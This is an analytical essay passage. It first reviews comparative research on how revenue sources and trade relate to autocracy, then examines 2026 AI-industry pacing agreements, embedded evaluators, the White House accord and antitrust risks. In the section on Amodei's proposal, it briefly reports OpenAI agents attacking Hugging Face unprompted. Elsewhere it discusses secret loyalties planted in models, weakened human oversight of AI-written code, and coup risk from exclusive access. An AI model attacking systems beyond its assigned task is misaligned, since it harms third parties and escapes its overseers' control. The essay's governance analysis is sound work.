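The political scientist Margaret Levi argued in 1988 that rulers who need taxes have to bargain with taxpayers. Taxes aren't voluntary in the sense used here, because a ruler punishes people who refuse to pay. But farmers can hide grain, work less or move away, so a ruler collects more if they cooperate willingly. A ruler with a silver mine or oil has less need to persuade them.

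In *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States* (2009), Blanton and Fargher predict that rulers who depend on taxpayers will provide more public goods, accept more limits and be easier to hold to account. They complain that earlier tests of such theories used little evidence and often looked only at Europe and the Mediterranean. In a 2008 book, they had already compared 30 premodern states from around the world. They examined where each state's revenue came from, what public goods it provided, how it organised its officials, and how far anyone could control its rulers.

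The comparison in *Collective Action in the Formation of Pre-Modern States* strongly supported most of the theory. The main surprises concerned control over rulers, the part most relevant to whether power was shared. Good public services are an unreliable sign that power is dispersed, because a ruler may build roads and pay honest officials to raise more tax without letting anyone remove him.

In *Collective Action in State Building, Past and Present* (2017), Blanton compared premodern states with modern ones and reported roughly similar proportions of more and less collective states in the two groups. Modern countries trade far more than ancient ones did, so a larger share of them should be collective if trade has a strong general tendency to disperse power. However, other changes, such as modern weapons and police, could have had the opposite effect.

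### Scoring power directly

*The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, 2026) measures the concentration of political power instead of inferring it from wealth. It scores 40 cases from 31 societies in Europe, Asia and the Americas on an index from 0 for the most collective government to 6 for the most autocratic. Up to four points depend on how concentrated power was, and up to two on how far ordinary people were excluded.

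The specialists who did the scoring looked for signs that survive in ruins as well as in texts. They gave higher scores for walled palaces, throne rooms and monuments to one ruler, and lower scores for council halls, several centres of authority and large open squares. Athens, for example, had a hall built for its council, while the Maya city of Tikal had throne rooms inside a palace complex.

They then checked how closely various conditions tracked the index.

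| Condition | Share of variation in the index it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Revenue the ruler could easily monopolise | 54% |
| Officials chosen for loyalty or kinship instead of ability | 53% |
| Inequality in graves and valuable goods | 37% |
| Levels of political hierarchy | 17% |
| Population | 11% |
| Time since farming began | 5%, which could easily be chance |

These shares overlap, so they can't be added. The first row counts royal estates, slavery or other forced labour, and control of mines or long-distance trade routes. Slavery is itself a form of domination, so part of the link with autocracy is unsurprising. Fees from a local marketplace count instead as revenue that depends on the population.

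Trade can therefore strengthen a ruler or make the ruler depend on other people's cooperation. A ruler who controls the only mountain pass can charge every caravan, because the traders have to pay or turn back, but one who taxes a market has to keep buyers and sellers coming. Acemoglu and his co-authors found a similar division in the Atlantic trade, which mostly strengthened the crown where the crown controlled it.

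The weak link with population is encouraging for people who hope that large groups can cooperate without a single ruler. Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues class the Mexican cities of Teotihuacan and Monte Albán as relatively collective, and Monte Albán stayed that way for more than a thousand years. No continent was consistently more autocratic than the others.

The percentages call for caution for several reasons. Seven of the 40 cases are Rome at different times, so they aren't independent tests. The researchers chose societies they knew well, and the same experts scored both a government and its revenue. Many of them knew the theory under test, which could have influenced how they scored unclear cases. The link with inequality is also partly built into the scoring, because a palace much larger than ordinary houses raises the autocracy score, and rulers' graves beside monumental buildings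 raise the inequality score.

Even if the link with revenue is real, the causation could run in either direction. A silver mine may give a king less reason to consult his subjects, but a king who already dominates them can also seize a mine more easily. Data on when each society gained its mines and lost its councils would help to distinguish these explanations, but only four of the 31 societies have scores for more than one period.

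### Does trade make countries more democratic?

Economists have better records for the period since 1870 and can try to separate cause from effect. Ernesto López-Córdova and Christopher Meissner used geography to do this in *The Impact of International Trade on Democracy* (2008). Belgium is close to several large economies and New Zealand is far from all of them, so even without knowing their politics, one can predict that Belgium will trade more. If countries whose locations favour trade also tend to be more democratic, trade may be the reason.

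In a 2005 version of the study, López-Córdova and Meissner found that trade had a positive effect on democracy from about 1895 onwards. Between the world wars, countries more exposed to trade were less likely to become authoritarian. For the years after 1945, they estimated that a large but not extraordinary increase in trade could make Indonesia, Russia or Venezuela as democratic as France or the United States. An effect that large is hard to believe. The method may overstate it, because neighbours also send each other ideas, migrants and sometimes armies, so a country's location could affect its government even if it traded nothing.

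In *Democracy and Globalization* (2008), Barry Eichengreen and David Leblang also studied 1870 to 2000 and found that openness and democracy encouraged each other, with exceptions in some times and places. This matches the two-way relationship between dispersed power and voluntary dealings described in *Gaming the Future*. It also means that a simple correlation between trade and democracy exaggerates trade's effect on democracy.

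Other methods give different results. Roberto Rigobon and Dani Rodrik, in *Rule of Law, Democracy, Openness, and Income* (2005), found that trade slightly reduced democracy while strengthening the rule of law. If that is right, a country can get better at enforcing contracts without sharing political power more widely. The sixth premise, about enforcement, could then be true even if the overall claim is false.

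In *Economic Integration and Democracy* (2018), Marco Tabellini and Giacomo Magistretti used cheaper air transport to study how trade affects democracy. Planes shortened the journey between some countries much more than between others, so trade between those countries grew for reasons unrelated to politics. This allowed Tabellini and Magistretti to follow each country from 1950 to 2014 instead of comparing different countries with each other. Trade made countries more democratic, but mainly when they traded with democracies. If trade worked by making merchants rich enough to resist their rulers, it should matter much less whether their customers lived in democracies. Tabellini and Magistretti think it more likely that democratic ideas spread through trade.

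Foreign trade is also a poor measure of voluntary cooperation. It includes cotton picked by slaves and weapons sold to dictators, but not a loan between neighbours or a village irrigation scheme. Democracy scores rate governments and barely measure private power. The United States was a democracy by most such measures in the 1880s, when Standard Oil's trust dominated the country's oil refining.

### Which findings recur

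A pattern deserves more confidence if it appears in separate data sets that different people collected. By that standard, the link between autocracy and revenue that rulers can easily monopolise has the most support. It appears in Blanton and Fargher's 30 states and in the 40 cases from 2026. Some studies of modern oil exporters also support the link, though others dispute it. The two premodern comparisons aren't fully independent, because the later one adopted the earlier one's theory and definition of such revenue.

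| Possible driver | Where it appears | How far it recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that needs little cooperation | Two sets of premodern states, some oil studies | Across several datasets, with disputes |
| Scarce land or few places to go | House sizes, early farming regions | Two kinds of evidence, both about inequality more than power |
| Larger populations and more political levels | House sizes, the 2026 index | Twice, but only weakly linked to autocracy |
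| Iron and horse riding | House sizes | One dataset |
| Foreign trade | Modern countries | Several studies, but the direction depends on the method |

Scarce land and monopolised revenue both make it easier for some people to do without others, either because workers have nowhere better to go or because the ruler doesn't need people's taxes. Neither finding depends on how many deals people make, so they fit the first premise and the argument about outside options better than the broader claim that more cooperation disperses power.

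The researchers could compare only societies that left remains or records, and these may differ from societies that left none. Suppose half of all collectively governed towns failed within a century and left little to dig up. Researchers would mostly find the towns that lasted, so shared power would look more stable than it was. Monte Albán's thousand years show that shared power can last, but we can't infer from them how often it does.

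None of these studies includes AI systems. Even the rulers with the richest mines needed miners and guards, so a ruler whose machines did nearly all the work would be far outside the range of these comparisons. Extending the trend to such a ruler would suggest more autocracy, but the trend may not hold beyond the cases it is based on, and no past society can be used to check.

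## Agreements among AI developers and governments in 2026

The companies that build AI systems have started to make agreements with each other and with governments. In 2026, the heads of several leading developers said that the industry should slow down, and six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. The United States and China also agreed to keep talking about AI. These parties already hold much of the power in AI, so their agreements are an early test of how cooperation among the most powerful affects everyone else.

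### Who leads in AI

No developer has a long lead. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the most advanced work and that others will struggle to catch up, but he gives no figure for their share. In November, Google claimed first place on an index of coding agents, so the order may still change quickly.

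Computing capacity is more concentrated, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlling most of it, according to Stead and Hobbs. Some of these suppliers also own parts of the developers. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at about 27% and notes that Amazon holds a stake in Anthropic. An agreement among developers would therefore include fewer independent parties than the number of developers taking part.

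### What they proposed and signed

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (the frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports. Amodei signed the letter.

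The letter did not commit anyone to slowing down. Its signers acknowledged that no company could risk doing so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was worried that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He pointed to an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He wanted developers to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits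 to the speed of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Under his proposal, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic only to the evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, supported the call but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

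On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the one-page accord as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, but the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

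A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the US had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either of them builds. Amodei's plan would keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. China Daily, a state newspaper, called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with regulation inside the United States may be better than waiting for an international deal.

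### What the companies did next

By mid-October, six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, were working inside Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing the redacted material.

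Anthropic thus gave up some of its ability to keep bad news quiet. But it chose the evaluators itself, and Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic's other partners have weaker rights. SecureBio, for example, which is checking a chapter on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks developers have given less access than they promised because they have intellectual property to protect.

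On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily. The company had postponed its next model's pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data) from November to January. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving over a hundred more, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It would also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

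Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original training date and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to continue. However, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, but outsiders can't easily tell how much it cost the company.

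Anthropic released new models in September and November, and Google released four between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic had paused some general releases and delayed one training run, but by early December its competitors showed little sign of slowing down too.

One of the security measures may make companies larger. Amodei said that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever possible, and that its AI model Claude had sped this up. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies fell that day. Contrary to the second premise, AI made it easier for Anthropic to stop buying from others, though one company's choice is weak evidence.

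### How slowing down could prevent a decisive lead

The best argument that these agreements could keep power dispersed is that a small lead can matter much more when AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a developer finishes a model three months before its closest competitor, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. The leader's second model takes six months, the third takes three, the fourth takes six weeks, and so on. The competitor follows the same schedule three months later. Fifty-one weeks after finishing its first model, the leader has six models and the competitor has two. The lead is still three months, but it now amounts to four generations of AI, which might be enough to win a contest over markets or weapons.

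Now suppose both must wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Successive models are then more than 90 days apart, so a lead of about 90 days can't exceed one generation. The largest possible gap in generations is the lead divided by the waiting period, rounded up. With the same lead, a 60-day wait would allow a gap of up to two generations, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow up to seven.

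This supports the legal limit Amodei wants more strongly than it supports the limit his company has adopted. Häggström makes a related criticism in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), calling a 14-day wait wholly inadequate. In his example, dangerous capabilities are six generations away, so waiting 14 days each generation would add only 12 weeks in total, while waiting 90 days would add almost 18 months.

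By the same calculation, all the leading developers have to wait. A company that waits alone loses 90 days per generation to anyone who doesn't, so a careful leader could lose its lead to a careless competitor. The benefit also depends on the lead being short. If the leader were two years ahead, a 90-day wait would still allow a gap of nine generations.

Outside evaluators with good access could also replace some of the human oversight that is lost as AI writes more code. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, so fewer people may be in a position to notice if someone gave a model a secret loyalty. Six evaluators can't watch everything, but a plotter inside the company would have to worry about what they might find and publish.

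### How the same agreements could protect the leaders

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead in AI. Cartel members want something similar from a production quota, which lets each of them produce less without losing its place in the market. A successful agreement could therefore be good for safety and also preserve the current ranking of developers. The similarity doesn't show that Amodei's motive is commercial, since few companies would join a plan that weakened their position.

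Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. In his November essay, Amodei partly accepts this criticism by calling for laws and saying that nobody should fully trust technology companies to regulate themselves.

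Musk's version of pacing would concentrate power the most. If developers continued their research but kept the results from the public, the gap between their capabilities and everyone else's would grow every month. Forethought fears that this kind of exclusive access could enable a coup. A company may still be justified in withholding a model that helps people make weapons, but it should then face limits on how it uses the model internally.

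Rules can also keep out newcomers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that if the rules apply only to leading developers with "armies of lawyers", those companies will end up writing the rules and shutting out competitors. The cost of compliance may not be the main problem. If an evaluation team costs $5 million a year, it would take up 10% of a start-up's $50 million budget, but a start-up that size isn't building frontier models, and Amodei's rules wouldn't apply to it. For a challenger that spends $5 billion on computing power, the team's cost would equal 0.1% of that spending.

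Delay would hurt a newcomer much more than an established developer. AI Central notes that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. If established developers design a test around the methods they already use, a newcomer with a different but equally safe design could spend months proving that it is safe while its customers sign contracts elsewhere. Le Pogam also worries about who would restrain the officials with the power to shut AI systems down.

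Developers that cooperate for safety could end up merging their efforts. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. Keeping that promise would end a dangerous race between two leading developers, but it would also put the resources of both behind one project.

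### What antitrust law allows

An agreement between competitors to produce less is illegal in most countries, and an agreement to innovate more slowly can be too. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause by AI labs. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reaches a similar conclusion, because a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output or innovation under the Sherman Act. Exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection.

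Good intentions might not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that they couldn't justify the agreement by claiming competition itself was dangerous.

A European antitrust case suggests which agreements among AI developers might be legal. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission allowed some of their other cooperation, such as agreeing on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. By analogy, AI developers would run less legal risk by agreeing on how to test a model for dangerous abilities than by agreeing on how capable the next model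 may be. But a limit on capability might be what prevents a dangerous race.

In September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on the day of Amodei's first essay, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs object to a private agreement among competitors, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

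Anyone who accuses the companies of illegally agreeing to hold back would have to prove that an agreement exists. Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of one, and the companies released many new models that autumn, which makes it harder to argue that they were jointly holding back. The accord's regular meetings could create more legal risk than the essay did, because competitors who meet to discuss safety can easily start to discuss release dates.

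Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that developers could begin without waiting for an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes another way to structure safety talks. The dispute is partly about how much a waiver would cover. A waiver that let companies share details of a security flaw would give them little power over customers, while one that covered any discussion of the pace of AI development could protect a cartel.

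### A comparison with a cartel

The table compares the agreements and proposals with an ordinary price cartel.

| Agreement | What it restricts | Who is left out | Who monitors | Who punishes | Who outside can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price cartel | Prices or output | Customers | The members | The members, by cutting prices | Courts and competition authorities |
| Employees' letter | Nothing | People outside the companies | Nobody | Nobody | Anyone, since it is public |
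| METR at Anthropic | Secrecy about risks | Evaluators Anthropic didn't choose | METR | Nobody directly | Anyone who reads METR's findings |
| White House accord | Little, but it requires controls and audits | Developers that didn't sign, and the public | An auditor each company picks | Nobody | Critics, but with no formal role |
| Joint limits on pace (proposed) | The speed of progress | Customers and Chinese developers | Embedded evaluators | Undecided | Courts, unless a waiver prevents it |
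| Amodei's proposed law | Unsafe training and early use of new models | Developers below the frontier | Government or approved testers | A public authority | Voters, lawmakers and courts |
| US–China channel | Nothing | Other countries | The two governments | Nobody | Other governments, but with no formal role |

None of the agreements in force limits what members may produce, so they lack the main feature of a cartel. They are also too weak to restrain a member that wants to move faster than the others. Joint limits on how fast members develop AI could restrain such a member, but of all the possible agreements, these would most closely resemble a cartel.

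Monitoring could support either a safety agreement or collusion. Competitors can see each other's prices but not a training run inside a data centre, so a secret agreement to slow down would be easy to break. Good evaluators would make cheating easier to spot, which would help a safety agreement last. They would also help collusion last if they told each company what its competitors were planning. Keeping the evaluators' work separate and publishing their conclusions about risk reduces the danger of collusion. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing.

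Under the accord, companies choose their evaluators, so a company could replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but a bank doesn't choose its supervisor. If a public body assigned evaluators and paid them from a fee on all developers, a company couldn't get rid of one by refusing to renew a contract. The public body would need protection from a government that wanted favourable findings about a company it supported.

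The form a limit on training takes determines whether newcomers can still compete. Suppose three developers use 50, 40 and 10 units of computing power for training and agree to cut their use by a fifth each. They would then use 40, 32 and 8 units, so their shares would stay the same, and a newcomer with no past use would have no allowance. A waiting period that starts when a company finishes training a model would apply to newcomers on the same terms as to Anthropic or OpenAI.
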